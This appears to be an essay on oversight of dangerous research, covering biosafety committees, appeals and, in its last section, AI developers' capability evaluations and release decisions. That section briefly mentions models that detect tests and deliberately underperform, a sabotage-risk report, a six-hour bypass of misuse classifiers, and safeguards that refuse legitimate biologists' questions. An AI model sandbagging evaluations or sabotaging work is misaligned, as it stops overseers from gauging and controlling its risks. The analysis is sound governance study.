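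In June, slides from NIH (2026) set out two options for the riskier microbes. NIH could keep approving every request to lower containment, or it could approve the first and let IBCs handle later ones. It chose the latter in its draft biosafety policy, published on 19 August as NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The draft would replace the Guidelines and cover natural disease-causing microbes as well as altered ones. It sorts microbes into four risk groups, and a request to lower containment for Risk Group 3 or 4, the two most dangerous, would proceed as follows:

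1. The committee's chair or the biosafety officer sends NIH the committee's risk assessment, with any data showing that the microbe is weaker than usual.
2. NIH decides. Until it does, the committee may not approve the lower level.
3. If NIH agrees, it publishes its decision.
4. Other committees may then approve the same lower level for that kind of research without asking NIH, or they may insist on stricter precautions.

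A committee could lower containment for the milder microbes in Risk Group 2 without NIH approval. The draft is separate from the ITPRB's review of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which concerns whether an agency should fund the work.

Precedents should save time and make committees more consistent. They also create a new kind of dispute, because somebody has to decide whether a second project is enough like the first to be covered. For experiments on drug resistance, the existing Guidelines give that decision to NIH, which must find "no substantive differences" and no important new information. The draft has no comparable test for lowered containment and seems to leave the comparison to the committee. A researcher who wants the cheaper laboratory will stress the similarities. If NIH's first decision was mistaken, committees across the country could repeat the mistake.

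The draft would require NIH to publish the requests it approves, but not those it refuses. A committee could therefore learn that NIH had accepted biosafety level 2 for one weakened strain without learning that it had refused the same level for a similar strain, or why. Publishing refusals with reasons would make the precedents much more useful. The draft also promises decisions "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline.

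Other changes would let committees spend more time on hard cases. The full committee must currently review every project that needs its approval, but the draft would let one member or a small group approve listed kinds of low-risk work (NIH, 2026). The draft would also create a national centre to analyse accidents and near misses, including those that institutions report voluntarily and in confidence. Ritterson and Casagrande asked for something like this in 2017.

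Comments on the draft policy closed on 19 October, and no final version seemed to have appeared by early December. The policy would take effect six months after the final version appears, so the old Guidelines still apply.

### Cambridge, 1976

Bodies other than NIH sometimes have the power to overrule a university's committee. In 1976, the year after scientists at Asilomar agreed on how recombinant DNA research might resume, Harvard was planning a special laboratory for it. A local weekly newspaper drew attention to the plan, and the Cambridge City Council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its original Guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes high school students opening the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land".

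On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to *Current Opinion* in Science for the People, a magazine of politically radical scientists. The moratorium covered experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at P3 and P4, the two strictest levels of containment at the time. The council also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board, and later extended the moratorium by three months.

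James Sullivan, the city manager, chose residents for the board, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse who was also a social worker, and a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner chaired it. In his letter to the council, City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. He also decided against a board of biologists, since the city was involved only because biologists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without "preconceived views".

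Because the city lacked expertise, the board could hire scientific consultants, with Sullivan's approval, and ask the Harvard and MIT biohazards committees for reports, but these experts had no vote. Sullivan also wanted the universities to let the health commissioner attend their committees' meetings and to send him the minutes.

Sullivan asked the board to consider whether P3 research "may have any adverse effect on public health". If taken literally, that test would be impossible for any researcher to pass, because almost any activity may have some adverse effect. The members evidently applied a more lenient test, since they recommended that P3 work go ahead under NIH's Guidelines, with additional restrictions of their own. The council ratified their proposals on 7 February 1977, seven months after voting for the pause (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

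The citizens agreed with NIH on the main question but added some precautions, and they seem to have won the respect of both sides. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement", and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported it, was also impressed. Two professors don't represent the public, but it is unusual for someone to praise a board that ruled against him, as Wald did.

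The decision has also held up fairly well. Later experiments with polyoma virus in mice supported letting this sort of work continue, and they suggest that the city's additional precautions were probably stricter than most of it needed. The delay lasted seven months, but Harvard was still planning its laboratory, so it may have been disrupted less than a team already at work would have been. The city kept some control afterwards. In December 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) described three of the board's members advising a new citizens' committee on how to monitor the research.

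### Boston University, 2022

Across the river in Boston, the argument began after the experiments were over. In October 2022 a team led by the virologist Mohsan Saeed posted a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than earlier variants. The team had made a hybrid of Omicron and the original strain and tested it in mice. The university's IBC and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work, which took place in a level 3 laboratory. The commission also requires at least 30 days' notice before a new project at that level begins.

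The *Daily Mail* then reported that scientists had created a deadly new strain "with an 80 percent kill rate". Emily Erbelding, an official at NIAID, said that the university should have discussed the experiments with the agency. According to McKnight's Senior Living, she complained that the team's grant application had not made clear that the work might enhance the virus. If NIAID had known beforehand, it could have considered sending the work to the federal panel for enhanced pathogens.

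The university said it had not told NIAID about the experiments because it had paid for them itself and because they were not gain-of-function research. Ronald Corley, the laboratory's director, admitted that the rules were "a murky world", as quoted in Offord's *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*.

Whether the hybrid was more dangerous depends on which virus it is compared with, as in the EcoHealth dispute. Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reports that the hybrid killed eight of ten mice, while the original strain killed all six. Omicron killed none. The hybrid was therefore deadlier than Omicron and apparently milder than the original strain, though the numbers are too small to be sure. If the hybrid and the original strain were equally lethal and 14 of the 16 mice died, both survivors would still be in the hybrid group 38 per cent of the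 time (10/16 × 9/15). Earlier studies provide better evidence that the hybrid was milder, because the original strain killed every mouse of this sensitive type in those studies too.

David Ho, a virologist at Columbia University, worried about how the hybrid compared with Omicron, because the hybrid could evade many antibodies and was more harmful than the variant then circulating. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, thought the risk was fairly low, since newer variants had already outcompeted both parent viruses and would probably outcompete the hybrid too. Bloom's argument is stronger on the chance of a pandemic, which the federal rules were mainly meant to address.

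The experts whom Zimmer and Mueller (2022) interviewed disagreed more about the procedure than about the danger. Syra Madad, an epidemiologist on NSABB, thought the proposal met the criteria for federal review. Some scientists expected that a review would have approved it anyway. The government's rebuke to Boston looked arbitrary because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had run similar experiments. The FDA said its work fell outside the rules because its scientists had not set out to make the virus more potent. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University replied that a study needs review if anyone could anticipate a more dangerous strain. He is right, since the rule applied to results that people could reasonably anticipate, whether or not they wanted them.

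NIH asked the university on 20 October why the paper had cited five NIH grants. The university replied that two had paid for shared equipment and belonged in the paper, and that the other three were there by mistake, according to *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* on its own news site, The Brink. This supports the university's claim that it paid for the experiments. It also shows that a test based on funding can be weak, because a university with federally funded equipment and expertise can pay for the most contentious experiment itself. The outcome of NIH's wider inquiry into whether the study fell under its oversight does not seem to have been widely reported.

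The local committee could not have settled this dispute, however well it did its job. It had to decide whether the laboratory could handle the virus safely, but NIAID wanted to know whether the study might create a pathogen that called for federal review.

Luis Martinez-Sobrido and Chengjin Ye, virologists at the Texas Biomedical Research Institute, avoided the problem by asking NIAID first. They already had a grant from the agency and wanted to do nearly identical experiments. NIAID and their IBC agreed, on condition that they stop and report quickly if the virus became significantly more harmful in animals or grew significantly better in cells. Martinez-Sobrido said his obligations were clear, though "significantly" could lead to the same argument that EcoHealth and NIH had about growth.

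### What each intervention added and cost

| Who stepped in | What this added | What it lacked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, on requests to lower containment | Authority over every IBC it funds, and a wider view than one institution has | Knowledge of the particular laboratory | No fixed deadline |
| The Cambridge board | Independence from the scientists, and public trust | Much expertise of its own | Seven months |
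| The Boston Public Health Commission | A local authority outside the university | Power to decide whether federal review was due | At least 30 days' notice for new level 3 projects |
| NIAID, before the Texas experiments | The funder's agreement and a stopping condition | Independence from research that it paid for | Not reported |
| NIH, after the Boston experiments | A corrected list of grants | Any chance to change the experiments | A letter within a week; no widely reported end to the wider inquiry |

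The Cambridge board was the slowest of these and probably did the most to build trust. Its members had no grants at stake, and they set their conditions before Harvard's laboratory opened, when they could still affect what happened there. NIH had far more expertise and authority in 2022, but used them too late to reduce any risk from the experiments. Its public criticism may even have reduced trust in a study that two local bodies had approved.

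Uncertainty about when a funder might object can also lead researchers to cut back or withhold work. In the article that *Scientific American* reprinted from *Nature*, Ho said that he had scaled back some research on how the virus evades antibody drugs, which NIAID had not funded. He also decided not to publish the findings because he worried about how the agency's officials would see it. The findings included mutations that later appeared in Omicron's descendants. Nobody ordered him to stop, so a count of refusals or delays would not include his case.

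In both Cambridge and Boston, outsiders became involved after a newspaper story. The Guidelines list the experiments that a committee must refer to NIH, but for other work that raises "important public health issues" they say only that it may consult. A committee that is divided or lacks the relevant expertise can therefore vote without seeking outside advice. A rule that sent a project to NIH whenever, say, two members asked for outside advice would catch some of those cases before the work began, but it would also delay a few harmless projects.

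## Appeals by researchers, and objections to approvals

David Ho shelved his findings because he worried about how NIAID would react. Nobody had refused him anything, so he had nothing to appeal. Researchers who are refused can usually ask for a review, but people who think a committee was wrong to approve a project seldom can.

"Appeal" covers four procedures. In a reconsideration, the body that made the decision looks at it again, as NSABB did with the H5N1 papers in March 2012. In a review by a superior, someone higher up in the same organization checks the decision. An independent panel consists of people who took no part in the decision and don't answer to those who did. A court mostly considers whether the decision was lawful, rather than whether it was wise. In disputes about undemonstrated hazards, researchers usually want someone to replace the committee's judgment with a better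 one, but many of the reviewers they can reach have no power to do that.

### Who can overrule a committee

Cox (2009), in *IBC Application Appeals by the Principal Investigator*, set out the procedure at Mississippi State University:

1. The researcher writes to the chair of the institutional biosafety committee (IBC).
2. The chair puts the appeal on the agenda of the next meeting, or may call a separate one if the researcher's funding can't wait.
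3. The researcher may attend to defend the appeal, and the biosafety officer sends her the committee's decision in writing.
4. If she is still dissatisfied, she may go to the institutional official, who is the vice president for research. He may ask the committee to consider the project again.
5. He may not approve research that the committee has not approved.

Suppose the committee refuses to let a virologist work at biosafety level 2, and the vice president thinks it misread her animal data. He can send the case back with his reasons, but the same members vote again, and a second refusal is final. The procedure combines reconsideration with a weak form of review by a superior.

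There is a good reason not to let the vice president overrule refusals. He is responsible for the university's research, including its grant income, so the person with the most to gain from a project could approve it. The drawback is that the same committee decides the case again. If it was wrong because it lacked a piece of evidence, the researcher can supply it and may well win, but a second vote will probably go the same way if the problem was that no member understands the virus.

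UT Arlington's *Appeal Process* covers disputes over dual use research of concern (DURC). The institutional official may appoint a panel of experts to examine the dispute, and may consult outsiders, including security experts and NSABB. The official can then deny the appeal or ask the institutional review entity (IRE) to reconsider parts of its decision. The IRE still has the last word on any approval, but it may hear from people who know more than it does. However, the official does not have to appoint a panel, and chooses its members if there is one. NSABB may also be hard to consult, since it entered the H5N1 dispute only after HHS asked it to.

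Both universities follow much the same principle as the federal regulation on human-subjects review boards. Under that regulation, an institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but may not approve one that it hasn't. A board that rejects a study must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The regulation does not require anyone else to hear an appeal.

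Some institutions go further than they have to. At Mid Michigan College, the board names a panel of at least three people, acceptable to both the board and the researcher, to review the study afresh. This is sensible because neither side can fill the panel with allies. But the panel's decision goes back to the board for final action, and no official can override a final disapproval. A board that ignored the panel would know that it was disagreeing with people it had accepted as fair.

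NIH's August 2026 draft biosafety policy aims in part to make IBCs more consistent with human-subjects boards. If that extended to the boards' rule on refusals, researchers nationwide would have a right to written reasons and a chance to respond, but not to review by a different body.

### What federal policy has required

Federal dual use policy used to require some form of appeal, although a narrow one.

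| | 2014 policy | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal within the institution | Required when the IRE finds that research is DURC | Required when the IRE puts research in either of the two regulated categories | Not mentioned |
| When the IRE finds no cause for concern | It must still report research with a listed pathogen and a listed effect to the funding agency | It should tell the agency, which may disagree | The agency checks the researcher's attestation |
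| Disagreement with the agency | The institution may ask the agency for advice | The agency consults the institution before its final decision | No procedure |

Under the U.S. government's 2014 policy, a researcher could appeal a finding that her work was dual use research of concern (DURC), but a colleague who thought the institutional review entity had missed a danger had no right to appeal. The funding agency might still catch the mistake, because it also received findings that research was not DURC, but only for research that involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven listed effects.

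The policy also provided no independent arbiter for disputes between institutions. Suppose two universities collaborate, and one IRE decides that the work is DURC while the other decides that it isn't. OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) records that five commenters raised problems of this kind, including who would arbitrate. OSTP replied that the institutions should work together, and made the one that held the grant responsible for consistent oversight. That institution therefore has to settle a dispute in which it is also a party.

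The U.S. government's 2024 policy kept the internal appeal and extended it to more research. In COGR's *Institutional Discussion on OSTP's Recent Report on DURC* (2024), a presentation for research universities, university compliance officers asked whether a researcher could appeal only the category or also the precautions that the IRE wanted. They also asked whether the funding agency had the final say on the category, which it apparently did, since it had to verify the IRE's assessment. The agency might therefore have overruled a researcher who won her appeal at the university. She had no right to appeal the agency's decision, though the agency promised to discuss disagreements with her institution.

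The U.S. government's July 2026 policy replaced both policies, and its text provides for no appeal at any stage. A university may keep its old appeal procedure, but the policy does not require one. A designated university official must certify every application before it leaves the campus. If a researcher says her work is harmless and the official disagrees, he can presumably refuse to certify the application, and she cannot apply.

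The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) does not have to show a researcher its reasoning or let her respond before the agency decides. If she is refused, the policy does not prohibit her from redesigning the experiment and applying again. That would help if the ITPRB disliked her method, but not if she thought it had overestimated the danger.

Agency guidance could fill the gap, as could the charter and procedures that the ITPRB must write for itself. In mid-November 2026, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. NIH's existing appeal process for grant applicants would be little use in the meantime. According to NIH's *Appeals of Initial Scientific Review*, it applies when researchers believe that peer review was procedurally flawed, and it does not cover funding decisions.

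### An appeal that the Board could not hear

A researcher who already has a grant may be better protected, because HHS has a Departmental Appeals Board that is separate from NIH and can review some NIH decisions. NIH ended one of the University of Hartford's training grants, which had nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, because the grant "no longer effectuates agency priorities". In its letter, NIH told the university that it had to appeal within NIH before going to the Board. The university did so, lost, and appealed to the Board on 30 June 2025.

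Karen Mayberry, the Board's acting chair, rejected the appeal on 15 December 2025, in a ruling published by HHS. She did not consider whether NIH had been right to end the grant. For grants of this kind, the Board can hear only four types of dispute: a refusal to pay or a demand for money back, a termination for breaking the terms of the grant, a refusal to continue a grant because of an earlier breach, and a finding that a grant was invalid from the start. NIH had not accused the university of breaking any terms, so the Board had nothing to review. NIH said the reference to an appeal in its letter was "standard language".

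When the Board's jurisdiction is in question, the chair asks the agency that made the decision for its opinion, which binds the Board unless it is "clearly erroneous". NIH therefore had considerable influence over whether the Board could review NIH's own decision. In this case its reading was plainly reasonable, and the university did not contest it. The fault lies more in the list of disputes that the Board may hear. In 2020 the White House budget office revised its guidance to let agencies end grants that no longer fit their priorities, but HHS never added such terminations to the list.

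Under the ruling, the Board can probably hear a scientist's appeal if NIH ends her gain-of-function grant because she broke the 2026 policy, but it can't if NIH ends the grant because such research is no longer a priority, even though nobody has accused her of anything. Suspensions are not on the list either, so the Board would probably have turned away the tuberculosis researchers whose work NIH paused in 2025. Since October 2025, new NIH grants have stated explicitly that the agency may end them over its priorities, to the extent that the law allows.

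Going to court has not been much easier. In August 2025 the US Supreme Court, ruling on an emergency request in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, found by five votes to four that challenges to NIH's grant terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mainly decides whether the government owes somebody money, so a researcher is unlikely to get far there by arguing that officials misjudged the danger of an experiment.

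### Fouchier's export licence

Ron Fouchier got a court to consider a rule that had obstructed his H5N1 paper, but he never got a lasting answer. In the spring of 2012, the Dutch government told him that sending the manuscript to *Science* in the United States would count as exporting sensitive technology, which required a licence under a European Union regulation on dual-use goods. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then contested the requirement itself, since it would also apply to his later papers.

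The regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and the medical centre argued that both exemptions covered the paper. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled against the centre. The court read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to stop the spread of weapons. It held that the research was not basic because it had a practical aim, finding out how the virus could become airborne. It also rejected the public-domain exemption because Fouchier had combined public methods in a new way and obtained new results.

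In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside without deciding whether the exemptions applied. The court held that the medical centre no longer had a legal interest in the case because it had received the licence it asked for.

The dispute was over whether the licence requirement applied, so neither court had to estimate how dangerous the virus was. The outcome could have been the same if everyone had agreed that the virus was mild. The appeal court's reasoning also makes it difficult to challenge a review body's authority, because a researcher who applies and succeeds has nothing left to appeal. To get a ruling, she must either be refused or go ahead without permission and risk prosecution. A government that grants every licence can therefore keep a doubtful requirement in place for years.

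### Courts and the end of the world

People who objected to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), by contrast, wanted courts to stop something that others had approved. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a writer, filed a lawsuit in Hawaii against the US Department of Energy and others. They wanted the collider stopped until after a further safety review, which they argued US environmental law required.

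The district court dismissed the case that September for lack of jurisdiction. The United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than a tenth of its cost, and did not control it, so the project was not a "major federal action" under the law. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must face a credible threat of harm, and Wagner had alleged only that the experiments might have adverse consequences. The judges added that CERN ran the collider, so even if it destroyed the Earth, the US government's failure to write an environmental report would not be the cause.

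Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to addressing the substance of a complaint. A German citizen wanted her government to use its CERN membership to act against the collider experiments. In February 2010 the court declined to take up her complaint because she had not coherently explained how the collider could cause the disaster she feared. The court held that general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. It also held that however great the feared harm, even the destruction of the Earth, she still had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and that harm.

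In terms of the rule p × C < B, the German court refused to let the enormous size of a possible harm (C) make up for the lack of an established probability (p). That position is defensible, and close to that of Sachs, who asks for credible evidence of a serious risk before the burden of proof shifts to the other side. It is harder to say whether the objectors should have lost under that standard. Physicists had called the evaporation of black holes an open question, but the objectors lacked a convincing reply to the remaining arguments for safety, such as the survival of dense stars.

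*The Black Hole Case*, the law review article on the collider's changing safety arguments, proposes that courts look at how a safety case was made, including whether its theories have been stable and whether its reviewers had a stake in the answer. Judges are used to weighing that sort of evidence, so a judge could have assessed it more easily than whether the physics was right. The objectors would have had an argument under this test, because most of the 2008 reviewers worked at CERN.

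In 1983 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved a University of California plan to spray plants with bacteria altered to protect them from frost. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued. A judge halted the experiment in 1984, and in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) an appeals court upheld that part of his order because NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The objectors had to show only that NIH had skipped a question the law required it to answer, not that the bacteria were dangerous.

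Researchers sprayed the bacteria outdoors in 1987, and the ecological damage that critics had feared did not follow. The objectors were probably wrong about the hazard, but their criticism of the review was probably sound. Their successful objection delayed the researchers' work for a long time, although new federal rules on such releases caused part of the delay.

### Why approvals are harder to appeal

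These cases suggest why the law treats researchers and objectors so differently. A researcher whose project is refused loses something definite and can explain what it is. A mistaken approval puts a small risk on many people, most of whom never hear of the project, and none of whom has a stronger claim than the rest. University procedures follow the same pattern. Cox gives the right to appeal only to a researcher named on the application.

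A few rules let people other than researchers appeal. Gullas College of Medicine's *Management of Appeals* (2026), a draft procedure for a research ethics committee in the Philippines, accepts appeals from researchers, sponsors and "other stakeholders". They must appeal within 30 days and state their grounds, and the same committee hears the case. A worried neighbour might qualify as a stakeholder, but would need to learn of the decision within those 30 days.

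There are decent arguments for not letting outsiders appeal against approvals. Delay alone can end a project, so an opponent may not need to win an appeal to stop it. Allowing many appeals also raises the chance of a mistake. If twenty objectors each brought an appeal, and each appeal had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a safe project, the project would survive all of them only 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). Scientists who work on unpopular subjects would suffer most. The system also already leans towards caution in one respect, because at many institutions an official can block a project that a committee has approved but can't approve one it has refused.

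The opposing argument is that appeals that only researchers can request will mostly correct wrongful refusals. In an invented example, a committee considers 90 safe projects and 10 dangerous ones, and gets one in ten of each wrong. It refuses nine safe projects and approves one dangerous one. A new panel, with the same error rate and the power to overrule, then hears an appeal against every refusal. On average, it approves 8.1 of the nine safe projects, but also 0.9 of the nine dangerous projects that the committee had rightly refused, so the number of dangerous approvals rises from 1 to 1.9.

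If the panel instead heard an objection to every approval, it would, on average, stop 0.9 of the 1 dangerous project and wrongly stop 8.1 of the 81 safe ones. Appeals and objections each change the outcome for nine safe projects for every dangerous one. Appeals against refusals therefore do good, on average, only when the harm from a dangerous project is less than nine times the benefit of a safe one. When the harm is greater, objections to approvals do more good. The usual arrangement may be right for a study that might at worst infect one laboratory worker, but it seems to be the wrong way round for one that might start a pandemic.

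The calculation assumes that the panel's mistakes are independent of the committee's and that people appeal indiscriminately. Objectors who chose their cases well would stop fewer safe projects. The calculation also leaves out fairness to the researcher, who surely deserves reasons and a reply regardless of the result.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for objecting to approvals that is open only to its employees. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position, including a decision that something is safe, can file a "differing professional opinion". Managers then appoint a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, including one from a list of names the employee suggests. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official and may ask for the record to be made public.

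Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should not run until its owner had shown it could withstand the shaking. The hazard was undemonstrated because no such earthquake had struck the plant. The panel disagreed, and in September 2014 the agency rejected his appeal. The plant kept running throughout, so the approval stood by default during the dispute. But Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision, and outsiders could read it.

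Osterholm had no such procedure available in 2012. When he complained about the NSABB meeting, the NIH official who replied was responsible for the board and had made the arrangements he was criticising. A biosafety committee or the ITPRB could adopt the NRC's procedure without much extra work. An outvoted member, or a technician in the laboratory, could refer an approval to a new panel within, say, 30 days. Such people know the details of the project, and there are too few of them to file an unmanageable number of appeals. If the panel thought the mechanism plausible and the possible harm very large, it could pause the work until it had finished its review.

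The procedure would not give the neighbours a say, and an employee may fear for her career if she objects to a colleague's grant. People can also use a right to object only if they learn about the decision in time, from minutes that record more than the outcome.

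## How AI developers decide after dangerous-capability evaluations

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. They write the rules, run most of the tests and choose which outsiders see the full results. An employee who thinks a release is a mistake usually has to object through a procedure the company wrote, and people outside the company seldom have any procedure for objecting.

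Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes what the company will do if a model has one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

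### Who tests, who recommends and who decides

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Its own experts, with some outside testers | Its own experts, with some outside testers | Its own experts, with some outside testers |
| Who recommends | The experts who draft the risk assessment | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | The staff who write the safety case, an argument that the risk is low enough |
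| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership | An internal governance body |
| Who else can step in | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some decisions | The board, which can reverse a decision | Nobody named for individual releases |
| How staff can object | Comment on the draft, or report a breach of the policy | Report a breach of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it | No procedure in the framework |
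| What happens if results are unclear | The company publishes its reasoning about the remaining risk | The advisory group can ask for more tests or stronger safeguards | An early-warning result prompts a response plan before the model reaches the dangerous level |

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in the company, receive the report and the colleagues' comments afterwards. A dissenting employee can reach the directors this way, but normally only after the decision. Anthropic can release a model without waiting for the next Risk Report, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases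 a significantly more capable one.

The board and the Trust must approve a report themselves if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This extra approval is sensible because a company could use that argument to excuse almost anything.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI says the group's guidance goes to the company's leadership "for final decisions".

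Anthropic and OpenAI can both take competitors into account under their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would determine the pace of development. It now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, but says it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model has made a strong case for safety. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly.

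In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was milder, arguing that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't honour in practice. Both points are fair, but an inconclusive argument about safety should have stopped a release under the old wording. Under the new wording, two executives may weigh such an argument against the benefits and the competition.

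### Showing a capability and failing to rule it out

One success can show that a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended test network. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

Suppose testers think beforehand that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could help amateurs make a weapon, and that their tests would reveal this ability 70 per cent of the time if the model had it (both figures are invented). If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is

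(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.07.

The tests usefully lowered the chance that the model had the capability from 20 per cent to 7, but few people would say they had ruled it out. To lower the chance to 1 per cent, the tests would have to detect the capability about 96 per cent of the time when it is present.

Whether that 7 per cent calls for extra safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic took on that burden in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

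That case has become harder to make. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work. By August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. A developer then has to rely on its safeguards, or on evidence about how a model behaves, instead of on evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

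### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, which it had never used before. They included separate programs, called classifiers, that try to block dangerous questions and answers, as well as tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give an amateur serious help with chemical or biological weapons, although it had not concluded that the model could. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model.

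Some of the evidence came from a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, but the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12) if both scores were at the ends of their margins. People who used Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day under its ordinary safeguards, scored 42 per cent.

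A better plan on paper doesn't mean someone can build a weapon, so the trial couldn't show whether the model was dangerous in practice. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would have released Claude Opus 4 with the same protections as Sonnet.

The main criticism was about security. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had amended its standard for protecting the model from theft to exclude sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. Anthropic argued that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by defeating the safeguards, which would give many people access, than through a theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model. That is plausible for this particular threat. But Anthropic made the change when it had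 the most to gain from it, and didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

Outsiders also tested the safeguards against misuse. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research group FAR.AI, reported soon after the release that a colleague had got past them on a chemical weapons topic within six hours. In August 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Anthropic had therefore been relying on weaker protections than it believed, though this doesn't mean that anyone exploited the gap.

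### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It was the first product OpenAI treated as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a level meant for products that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach.

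In February OpenAI had already described deep research, an earlier tool, as on the cusp of being able to help novices with known biological threats. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote that nobody could say for sure what the new product would enable, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Britain's AI Security Institute tested those safeguards before the launch and found several attacks that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI then patched the vulnerabilities.

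OpenAI's safeguards also refuse some legitimate questions from paying biologists, which counts against some sceptics' view that warnings of this kind are advertising because a product that might help to make a weapon must be impressive. A stronger criticism is that OpenAI gave up fairly little by being cautious. It had its safeguards ready and launched the product, so the case shows that it will add protections when the evidence is unclear, but not that it will delay a launch if the protections aren't ready.

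By the end of the year, OpenAI was applying the precaution more generally. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report mainly about cybersecurity, that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. A company that plans this way has less reason to argue over each borderline test, since it will have built the safeguards anyway.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, 2026

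Anthropic decided differently on Claude Mythos Preview because it believed the model had shown a dangerous capability. In April 2026 it announced that the model had made a leap in hacking ability and that it would not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that defenders would have a head start in securing their own software.

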